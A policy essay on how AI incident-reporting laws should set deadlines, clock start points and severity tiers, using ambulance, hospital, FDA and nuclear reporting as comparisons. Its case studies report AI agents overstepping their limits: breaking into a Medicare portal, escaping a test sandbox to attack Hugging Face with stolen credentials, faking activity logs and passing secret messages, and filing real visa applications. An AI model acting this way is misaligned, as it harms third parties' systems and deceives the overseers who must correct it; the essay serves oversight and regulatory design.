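Materiality is the least suitable trigger for a safety rule. Under the US securities rule, the four-business-day deadline starts running only once the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that it matters to investors. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but a break-in that embarrasses a foreign government may make no difference to a large company's share price, and then the clock never starts.

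### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, broke in and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

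- *19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m.* The agent breaks into the portal. (In the United States it was still 18 June, the date that many reports give.)
- *By 12 August.* OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- *10 September, 2.42 a.m.* OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
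- *11 September, 2.12 p.m.* The agency's security staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- *15 September.* They confirm that the vulnerability exists.
- *Nine days after the email.* The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after the date of the internal record. For each starting point, the table applies a 72-hour limit, as in New York, and a 15-day limit, as in California.

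| Clock starts at | 72-hour limit ends | 15-day limit ends | How late the email of 10 September would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach, 19 June | 22 June | 4 July | 80 or 68 days |
| The internal record, 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | 26 or 14 days |

These dates are only an illustration, since New York's act was not yet in force and the breach may not have counted as a reportable incident in California. The record shows only that OpenAI documented the breach no later than 12 August. If a reviewer recognised it a week earlier, a clock based on reasonable belief would have started then.

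The starting point matters more here than the length of the limit. Starting the clock at the internal record instead of the breach gives the developer 54 more days, while extending the limit from 72 hours to 15 days adds only 12.

A clock that started at the end of OpenAI's investigation would have been weaker still. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it planned to give the agencies a detailed account after the investigation, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company can delay like this without meaning to hide anything, but for at least 29 days OpenAI had a record of a security hole in a government server while the people who could fix it didn't know about it. The damage appears to have been small. The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and Fortune's *'Expressed my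 disappointment'* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister calling the data "not particularly sensitive".

### Making developers look

A deadline that starts with awareness could not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and the internal record. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who thinks the main lesson is how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to notice. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July had prompted it to review its agents' earlier activity.

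A law could require developers to search their agents' logs at set intervals, say every 30 days, for signs that an agent had entered someone else's system. If such a search had covered the Medicare run and found those signs, OpenAI would have known about the entry by 19 July at the latest.

Searching on that scale is expensive. Software has to do most of it, and people have to check what the software flags. If a filter wrongly flagged one run in a million, to use an invented figure, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms for staff to read. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real incidents. A developer could also comply with a search too crude to find anything, or keep fewer logs. The rule would therefore have to specify what behaviour to look for and how long developers must keep their logs.

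A "should have known" test starts the clock on the day a careful developer would have learned of the incident, so a company gains nothing by failing to look. A reasonable-belief test, by contrast, depends on facts the developer already has. The drawback of a "should have known" test is that a court may set the date too early, because the one telling log line among billions seems obvious in hindsight. Engineers also cannot work out in advance when their time will run out, which removes the main advantage of a fixed deadline.

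The two remedies work better together. If a developer skips a scheduled search, the law could treat the developer as knowing, from the day the search was due, whatever a proper search would have found. That gives the test a definite date in cases where the developer is most clearly at fault.

### A backstop, and the cost of starting too early

A backstop is a final time limit counted from the event itself, like the 15-minute limit after which a patient in England counts as having arrived. A 60-day backstop on the Medicare breach would have expired on 18 August, six days after the date of the internal record.

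The hospital rule was fair because staff could see the ambulance outside. An AI developer may search properly and still miss an incident. If it discovers the incident on day 70, after the deadline, reporting it means admitting that it broke the law, which is a strong reason to keep quiet. A sensible backstop would require the developer to report a late discovery at once and explain why its searches missed it, and would penalize only developers that had not searched. A backstop also needs an event with a date, so it suits a break-in but is harder to apply to a CV-sorting system that gradually rejects more and more women, because that change has no obvious first day.

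Ambulance services learned that a clock can also start too early. The clock was originally supposed to start once the call-taker had established the details of the call, though Bevan and Hamblin report "troubling variations" in how services recorded response times. A later rule started it as soon as the call connected, before anyone knew what was wrong. Turner (2017) reports in *The Ambulance Response Programme* that, under time-based targets, services dispatched vehicles before they knew the problem, sent several to the same patient and repeatedly stood vehicles down, while less urgent callers waited a long time. She blames time-based targets in general, but early dispatch is what one would expect when the clock is already running.

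England's solution was to start the clock at the earliest of three events. The Department of Health first tried this for serious but less time-critical calls, such as strokes. Under the 2017 version, as Healthcare Leader describes it, the clock for the most urgent calls starts when the call-taker identifies the problem, when an ambulance sets off or 30 seconds after the call connects. For less urgent calls, call-takers have up to 240 seconds for questions, up from 60, so they have time to think but can't delay the clock indefinitely.

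An AI rule could copy this structure. The clock would start at the earliest of the following:

1. Any employee or contractor learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred.
2. The developer acts as if one has, for instance by cutting off an agent in response to a suspected break-in.
3. A fixed period, perhaps five days, has passed since an outsider complained or an automatic alert met a set level of seriousness.

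The second event corresponds to sending the ambulance. An engineer may hesitate to cut off an agent, however, knowing that this will start a legal deadline. A short first notice reduces that risk because starting the clock then puts little burden on the company. Legislators who think the risk is still too high should drop the second event and keep the other two, because rapid containment matters more than a slightly earlier report.

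Starting the clock at the third event gives the developer time to dismiss false alarms. If the clock started at every alert, companies would send the authority speculative notices, much as ambulance services sent crews before they understood the calls.

### Recording each step separately

An incident form with only a single "date of discovery" leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) defines separate times for the steps of a call, including when BT, the telephone company, first tries to connect it to the control room, when a call-taker answers, and when the call-taker identifies the right category of response. An ambulance service cannot delay the first of these times by answering slowly, because that time depends on BT.

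An incident report could give the times of the event, the first alert, the first human review, the internal record, the decision to report and the notice. The regulator could then see whether a company had been slow to detect the event, decide to report it or write the notice. California's law requires too little for this. According to Gluck's summary, the report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the date of discovery, even though the 15-day deadline runs from that date.

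Recording six timestamps instead of one takes little extra work. The greater danger is that lawyers will tell staff to write less down, especially if the internal record starts the clock. English doctors had the same incentive when a patient's wait was counted only from the time someone recorded a decision. The deadline should therefore run from when employees knew of the incident, whether or not they wrote it down, and records should serve as evidence of what they knew. Outside evidence, such as a complaint from a server's owner, is particularly useful because the developer does not control its date. Audits should check whether the recorded times are true.

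### A deadline for the receiving authority

OpenAI's email did nothing to protect the portal until somebody read it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called how OpenAI notified the government unacceptable, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had written to a public disclosures mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. That criticism is fair, but Services Australia was slow too. It has a security operations centre that works around the clock, yet its staff checked the mailbox once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI's 10 September email had offered a briefing.

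A reporting law should name one address for reporting serious incidents, require developers to use it and require the authority to monitor it at all hours. It should also set the authority two short deadlines, one for a named official to acknowledge the notice and another for passing the warning to whoever owns the affected system. If no acknowledgement comes, the developer should have to phone the authority. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's reporting duties.

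Article 73 gives the authority seven days to take measures, which for the Medicare email would have ended on 17 September. Services Australia had begun to secure the portal by 14 September, so it would probably have met that deadline, but the Prime Minister's office would still not have known about the warning. A deadline for taking measures does not ensure that officials pass a warning on within government, so that step needs its own deadline.

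The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Delayed Hospital Handovers and Clinical Assessment of Patients Waiting in Ambulances* (2025) opposes policies that force an emergency department to take patients out of ambulances after a fixed time unless its staff have agreed. If the department is already full, such a policy adds to the overcrowding inside and may put patients at greater risk. An overloaded AI regulator would have the same problem. If it had to process every notice within a day, it could send automatic replies and leave the notices unread. Serious AI incidents are rare enough for a small on-call team to read and forward each notice within hours, but the regulator's own investigation should not have to finish by a fixed date.

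## Defining incidents and severity levels so that they are not relabelled

A developer that cannot delay the start of a deadline may still be able to choose a longer one. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's computers and stops a pumping station for an afternoon. Under the EU code of practice, according to act legal, the provider has two days to report if it calls this a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if it calls it a serious cybersecurity breach. If it decides that the event was not serious, it has no deadline. In California, too, a developer's label can determine whether it must report within 24 hours, within 15 days or not at all.

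The label is therefore worth money to whoever chooses it. Reclassification costs much less than responding faster.

### Ambulance calls

English ambulance services had the same kind of choice. The eight-minute target covered only Category A (life-threatening) calls, and the government let each service decide which calls qualified. Bevan and Hamblin report that the share of emergency calls in Category A varied fivefold between services, and that the variation persisted from 2001 to 2005. They conclude that the services must have applied consistently different standards. This variation doesn't prove gaming, because a cautious service might honestly label more calls as life-threatening.

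An ambulance service could meet its target by moving calls into or out of Category A, without reaching anyone sooner. Suppose the target is to reach 75 per cent of Category A calls in time, and the service reaches 70 out of 100. If it relabels seven of the late calls as less urgent, it has reached 70 out of 93, or 75.3 per cent. If it instead adds 20 minor calls from streets near the ambulance station, and reaches them all in time, it has reached 90 out of 120, or exactly 75 per cent.

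Staff at many ambulance services alleged that control rooms relabelled calls, either when they came in or after the crew had finished. Inspectors found hard evidence only once, and that service had to stop. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that some services had changed the categories of calls afterwards to suit the time the ambulance had taken. Relabelling is hard to prove because urgency is a matter of judgement, and a manager can usually defend either label.

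### Observation units in New Zealand

Hospitals relabelled places as well as patients, for example by calling trolleys in hallways "beds". The most detailed evidence comes from *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which examined records and 68 interviews from four hospitals. Staff at all four described gaming without being asked about it, including moving patients to short-stay units just before the six-hour limit. At one hospital, no surgical registrar worked overnight, so a surgical patient who arrived at 10 p.m. would stay in the emergency department until nearly 4 a.m. and then move to an assessment unit that one staff member called a "dumping ground".

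The earlier study by Tenbensel and colleagues shows how much waiting this could hide. At the hospital they call Hospital 4, the slowest quarter of patients had reported stays of at least 8.6 hours in 2009 and at least 5.0 hours in 2012. With time in short-stay units included, that minimum rose from 11.1 hours to 12.9. Some of the extra time may have been proper assessment by medical or surgical teams, because not every hospital could separate those teams' units from the emergency department's own.

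Hospital 4 also added easy cases to the count. It recorded patients referred by their family doctors as emergency visits, even though they went straight to the short-stay unit. In 2012, 24 per cent of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes, which made it much easier to reach 95 per cent within six hours.

Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the most but had little else in common. At Hospital 1, the chief executive put heavy pressure on emergency staff, who had few spare beds and used ward corridors. At Hospital 4, senior managers supported their staff and had opened a large new unit. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the gaming mainly to senior managers' strategies rather than dishonesty among nurses or doctors. Gaming increased once the early improvements ran out. The University of Auckland's *Health targets good politics, not always good policy* (2023) reports researchers'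 estimate that those improvements had saved about 700 lives in a year.

Short-stay units are not themselves a trick. A patient with a head injury may need eight hours of observation but no ward bed, and a quiet unit is a better place for that than a crowded emergency department. In *A Quality Framework and Suite of Quality Measures for the Emergency Department* (2014), New Zealand's National Emergency Departments Advisory Group gives three signs that a hospital is using its unit properly:

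- At least 80 per cent of patients leave within the unit's expected length of stay, generally 8 to 12 hours.
- Fewer than 20 per cent go on to an inpatient team.
- Fewer than 20 per cent of all emergency patients use the unit.

The share of observation patients who go on to an inpatient team is the most informative of these measures. A patient who goes home after a night's observation probably needed only observation, but if many patients move on to a ward, the unit is probably holding them until beds are free. A regulator can similarly judge AI severity labels by checking what happened after the developer chose the lower one.

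### Narrow definitions and low labels

A grave AI incident can go unreported because the legal definition does not cover it or because the developer labels it as less severe than it is. In the first case, the developer has broken no reporting rule, so an auditor can do nothing and lawmakers have to change the definition. In the second case, an auditor can compare the label with the facts.

So far, the main problem with defining AI incidents has been that the definitions are too narrow. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois essentially share. The best-known escape reached Hugging Face.

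### What happened at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes, largely from OpenAI's own account, an internal test of how well the company's models could hack. To measure this accurately, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other means. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

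Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI later said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

METR, a research nonprofit, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. METR and another research centre, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the two groups also agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure.

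### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The hack killed or injured no one and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

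The part of the definition on deception comes closer to applying, because the agents had faked logs. But it applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive their developer. Even without the exclusion, the state could have decided that the risk was not catastrophic enough.

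Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. Therefore, if California receives no reports, the public learns very little about how often models escape.

### Why OpenAI told the EU, and why the next developer may not

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, most likely because it had signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta add that the European Commission's guidance counts such breaches as serious incidents, but is not binding. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

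Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Bastians and Herbosch think it did, but warn that the Act may not cover later incidents. Fischer and Presta argue that the Act's definition may not cover even this attack, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

A future developer could point to two other limits in the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, except for testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this exemption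 applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems.

In the German case in The Next Web's headline, agents took over a website in May. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI reported the case anyway, though it is unclear under which obligation. A less cautious company could have decided that the same rules did not require a report.

### The amendments OpenAI requested

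In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

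This would have covered Hugging Face, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attacks. But the proposal deals with only one kind of harm, so it would probably miss an agent that shuts down a factory's control system without reading any confidential data.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case that would also fall outside it. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

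| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposal | A rule covering near misses and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | Reportable |
| German website, May | Not reportable, according to Mission Local | Unclear, since the agents stole nothing | Probably reportable |
| Visa applications, May and August | Almost certainly not reportable | Probably not reportable | Depends on how serious the possible harm must be |
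| An escape that staff stop inside the developer's own network | Not reportable unless it meets the deception test | Unclear | Reportable if it could have caused serious harm |

### Near misses and internal use

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends the broader rule in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It asks lawmakers to require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent cases only from independent researchers, government evaluators, voluntary disclosures and the companies that agents had breached. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had kept quiet, no reporting rule in California would have revealed it.

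The public record since July supports GovAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta say that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The same weakness can produce a harmless escape one week and a damaging one the next, so near misses are useful for finding it before it causes injury or catastrophe.

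Existing rules collect some of this information, but late. The EU code requires a provider's report on a serious incident to include any related patterns the provider has found, such as data on near misses, so the authority learns of near misses only after a serious incident.

The main objection is that a broad rule would produce too many reports. Developers run so many tests, many designed to provoke bad behaviour, that even if only a tiny share produced near misses, a small agency could overlook the one that mattered. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 sets a high threshold to avoid excessive reporting, counting an infringement of fundamental rights as a serious incident only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale.

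A careful definition of a near miss can prevent much of the relabelling. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have led to harm but did not, though it notes that this definition may not be workable as it stands. A narrower definition would count only cases in which a model got past a barrier that the developer was relying on. For example, if an agent tried to bypass an access restriction during a test, the attempt would count only if it succeeded.

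Not all near misses need an urgent report, either. California already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services recurring summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, as O'Melveny explains. The state could add to these summaries a count of near misses and a short description of each. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency on early findings. Voluntary sharing suits tentative research results, but it is a poor substitute for formal reporting of escapes, because the developer decides which ones to disclose.

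### Tiers based on facts

A wider definition brings more events under the law, and so gives developers more labels to choose from. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves them plenty of room to choose. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software might receive 50 complaints of discrimination and truthfully say it has no evidence of a large-scale problem, because it has not checked the other applicants.

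Cybersecurity has an older version of this choice. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, traditionally gave providers 30 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. A provider could request a "risk adjustment" if its own safeguards made a flaw less dangerous than the standard score implied. Lowering a flaw from high to moderate gave the provider 60 more days. Many such requests are reasonable, and the procedure's existence does not show that anyone has abused it. The provider also needs a government official's approval, which is a useful safeguard.

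AI rules can leave less room by basing each tier on facts that a second person could check. One possible version for AI agents is:

| Tier | Facts that put an incident there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has died or suffered serious injury, an essential service has stopped, or the model is still acting outside its authorisation | The Hugging Face attack while it was under way |
| 2 | The model entered another party's system without permission, took non-public data, or altered its own activity logs | The same attack after Hugging Face had stopped it |
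| 3 | The model got past a barrier or acted without authorisation in some other way, but did none of the above | The visa applications |

Such tiers are crude. Reading one harmless file on a stranger's server puts an incident in tier 2, while a subtle fault in a medical system might not fit any tier until somebody is hurt. For systems that make decisions about people, the rule could base severity on the number of people affected, or on the number exposed if nobody has yet counted those harmed.

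When a fact that affects severity is unknown, the higher tier should apply. For example, when OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data. Defaulting to the higher tier gives a developer a reason to investigate quickly, whereas defaulting to the lower one rewards it for not finding out. But the higher default also starts too many cases at the top tier, which can hide the urgent ones, so developers need a quick way to lower the tier once they have the facts.

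For each downgrade, the developer should record what new fact justified it, what evidence supports that fact, who decided and when. The person who decides should not be responsible for meeting the deadline. The original label should stay on the record, and a downgrade after a missed deadline should not erase the breach. Otherwise a developer could choose the category that fits the time already taken, as some ambulance services did in 2006.

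An auditor can then look at what happened to the downgraded cases. If several of them later needed emergency repairs, or the same behaviour returned and did damage, the developer has probably been downgrading too readily.

### Checking the share in each tier

Regulators should also publish how many incidents each developer places in each tier. In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the versions for legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce its own report on incidents. If California adopted tiers, that report could give the number of incidents in each without revealing how any model works.

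A sudden fall in the top tier's share is a warning sign. Suppose 20 per cent of a developer's incidents used to be in tier 1, and this year only two out of 40 are. At the old rate, the expected number would be eight. If each incident independently has a 20 per cent chance of being in tier 1, the probability of two or fewer is:

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.8⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.2 × 0.8³⁹ + 780 × 0.2² × 0.8³⁸ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0013 + 0.0065 ≈ 0.008

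The number 780 is how many different pairs of incidents there are among 40. A result this low would occur by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time, which is rare enough to justify an audit but does not prove gaming, for several reasons:

- The developer may have made its models safer.
- The old rate is itself uncertain. If the 20 per cent came from only ten cases out of 50, Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both periods, gives a probability of about 3.5 per cent.
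- Incidents are not fully independent, because one flaw can cause several of them.
- If a regulator ran the check on 20 honest developers, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that at least one would show a fall this large.

The number of cases in each tier helps to separate these explanations. If tier 1 falls from eight cases to two because the developer has relabelled six, the lower tiers should gain about six. They need not grow if tier 1 has shrunk because models have become safer. A new duty to report near misses would also reduce tier 1's share, by adding minor cases, but would not change the number of tier 1 cases. Few developers will have 40 serious incidents in a year, so the check will work only if the law covers near misses or the regulator combines several years.

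A comparison between developers is harder to interpret because their products differ. Auditors in Wales faced a similar problem when comparing Welsh and English ambulance calls. They analysed 471,000 calls and calculated that applying England's categories would have increased the number of Category A calls in Wales by only 0.6 per cent. An AI regulator could give an independent assessor a sample of incident descriptions with the labels removed. If the assessor repeatedly chose a higher tier than the developer had, that would be much stronger evidence of relabelling than a low share of high-tier incidents alone.

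The regulator should not turn the tier 1 share into another target. New Zealand's advisory group kept its measures for observation units out of routine performance reporting because it thought outside scrutiny would distort them. If a developer knew that a share below 10 per cent always led to an audit, it could keep the figure at 11 per cent by promoting a few trivial incidents to tier 1, much as an ambulance service could add easy calls to Category A. The regulator should therefore also audit some developers at random, whatever their share.

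## Setting the stages and lengths of reporting deadlines

A developer that reports an AI incident within hours will usually not know what caused it, how many people it affected or whether it is over. If it waits until it knows, it can write an accurate report, but the people who needed a warning may have gone weeks without one.

How much the delay matters depends on who will use the report. The owner of a hacked server needs to know immediately which server was hacked and which flaw was used, but doesn't need an explanation of the model's behaviour. A regulator looking for patterns across companies needs that explanation but can wait for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) lists similar uses for reports of cyberattacks (spotting trends, warning others, organising a response) and notes that they need different amounts of detail. Healey's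 *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) argues that governments should decide what actions a report is supposed to lead to before setting its deadline and questions.

American cyber rules already vary roughly in this way. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) summarises a federal review of them. Rules that protect consumers and privacy allow a week to two months after discovery, while agencies concerned with national or economic security typically want a report within hours or days.

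A staged report serves both kinds of reader, because the first notice, the updates and the final report each have their own deadline.

### The EU sequence

Suppose a provider learns on Monday 4 January 2027 that one of its models has caused a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, the first notice is due by Saturday 9 January. It can be incomplete, since the code requires only what the provider knows. If the incident is still unresolved, updates are due by 6 February and 6 March. If the provider resolves it on 20 March, the final report is due by 19 May, 135 days after the provider learned of the breach.

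Four weeks is a long gap at the start, when the facts change fastest. If the provider reports 200 affected people in its notice of 9 January and discovers two days later that there are 200,000, the fixed timetable lets it wait until 6 February to correct the number. A better rule would also require an update whenever the provider learns that the incident is much more serious than it reported.

The final deadline has a different weakness, because it depends on when the incident is "resolved", and the provider usually decides that. A provider can close the case too early to avoid the monthly updates, or leave it open and keep sending thin updates to put off the final report.

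### Software flaws and nuclear plants

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a much shorter first deadline. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The early warning needs to include very little beyond the fact that attackers are using the flaw and the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available. The duty is less than three months old, so there is no useful evidence yet on how well companies comply.

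American nuclear plants have worked to even shorter limits for decades. The operator must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. For example, a declared emergency must be reported within one hour, and a shutdown required by the plant's licence conditions within four. For more significant events, the operator must also submit a written report within 60 days of discovery. Because this deadline runs from discovery, the operator cannot postpone it by leaving the case open.

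| Regime | First notice | Next stage | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates at least every four weeks | 60 days after resolution |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaws | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe security incidents | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour notification |
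| US nuclear plants | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Further calls if the event gets worse | 60 days after discovery |

A nuclear operator can also retract a notice if later analysis shows that the event did not meet the reporting criteria. The agency leaves the original on its public list, marked as retracted, with the operator's explanation. This makes a one-hour limit bearable, because a mistaken notice does little lasting damage.

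AI developers would benefit from the same arrangement. An engineer who finds strange entries in a log may need a week to establish whether an agent entered someone else's server. If the company can't withdraw a notice, its lawyers will want to wait for the answer before reporting. The option to withdraw makes reporting on the first day much less risky.

Developers could also use retractions to game the deadline. A developer could file everything within 24 hours, earn a perfect punctuality record, and then withdraw the embarrassing cases once people had stopped paying attention. A retraction should therefore meet the same conditions as a downgrade to a lower tier.

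### How often companies meet fixed limits

Medicine has the largest records of companies reporting to a regulator against a deadline. When an American drug maker learns of a serious side effect that is not on the drug's label, it must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as soon as possible. Medical Xpress (2015) gives the outer limit as 15 calendar days after the company first receives the information. The Stanford Graduate School of Business says about 85 per cent of side-effect reports go to the companies first, so the FDA depends on drug makers much as an AI regulator depends on developers.

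*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how often the companies were late. According to BioPharma Dive, 160,383 of the 1.6 million reports in the study's sample from 2004 to 2014, or about 10 per cent, missed the limit. Roughly a quarter of the late reports concerned deaths, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

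Medical devices have a longer limit, 30 days from when the manufacturer becomes aware of a death, serious injury or malfunction. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

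- 71 per cent of reports arrived within 30 days.
- 4.5 per cent arrived after 31 to 180 days.
- 9.1 per cent arrived after more than 180 days.
- The remaining 15.5 per cent had missing or invalid dates.

The press release also says that "over 1.2 million" reports missed the deadline. That figure only makes sense if it includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among the reports with usable dates, about 600,000, or 16 per cent, were late.

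Manufacturers were late less often with reports of more serious outcomes, but more often with reports on high-risk devices. Dividing the late reports by all reports of each kind gives 7.4 per cent for deaths, 12.8 per cent for injuries and 14 per cent for malfunctions, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. These shares could change if reports of deaths lacked usable dates more often than other reports. By device risk, manufacturers were late with 22.4 per cent of reports on high-risk devices and 6.9 per cent of those on low-risk ones.

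In Minnesota Daily's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, Karaca-Mandic offered two explanations for the late reports. Investigations can take longer than 15 days, or firms might be holding back bad news. The first explanation is less convincing because the FDA doesn't expect a finished investigation by day 15, and companies can send later findings in follow-up reports. So allowing a report in stages doesn't ensure that the first stage arrives on time. Companies may still wait until they have something complete to send, especially if the first form is long.

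Extending the deadline for device reports from 30 days to 180 would have made only a third of the late ones punctual. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and concerned 13 devices. The cause looks more like a backlog or bad habit at a few companies than a deadline too short for the industry.

Both studies probably understate the problem. They include only reports that reached the FDA, and the device researchers warn that manufacturers may have given false dates. Karaca-Mandic adds in *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA* (Becker's Hospital Review) that a company could avoid the 15-day limit by classifying a serious event as non-serious. The device researchers also could not tell whether late reports had harmed anyone. Neither study has a comparison group without a deadline, so the studies show how often companies comply but can't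 show how much the deadline speeds up reporting.

### What goes wrong with short limits

A short deadline backed by a penalty can lead companies to report incidents unnecessarily. In Britain, organisations must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In September 2018, a few months after the limit took effect, deputy commissioner James Dipple-Johnstone told a business conference that the office was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting.

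Some of these callers wanted to be open and others wanted to protect themselves. Handling both by phone took little work, because a conversation replaced a file that somebody would have had to open, assess and close. The figure comes from the first months of a new law, and organisations may since have learned what to report.

The same official complained about empty notices. Some callers said that a breach had affected many customers but that their company's lawyers would not let them say more. The law lets organisations supply information in phases, so the callers could have given the facts they had. Hoefer explains that lawyers are cautious about AI incidents too because a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal protection for early reporters could make notices more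 informative.

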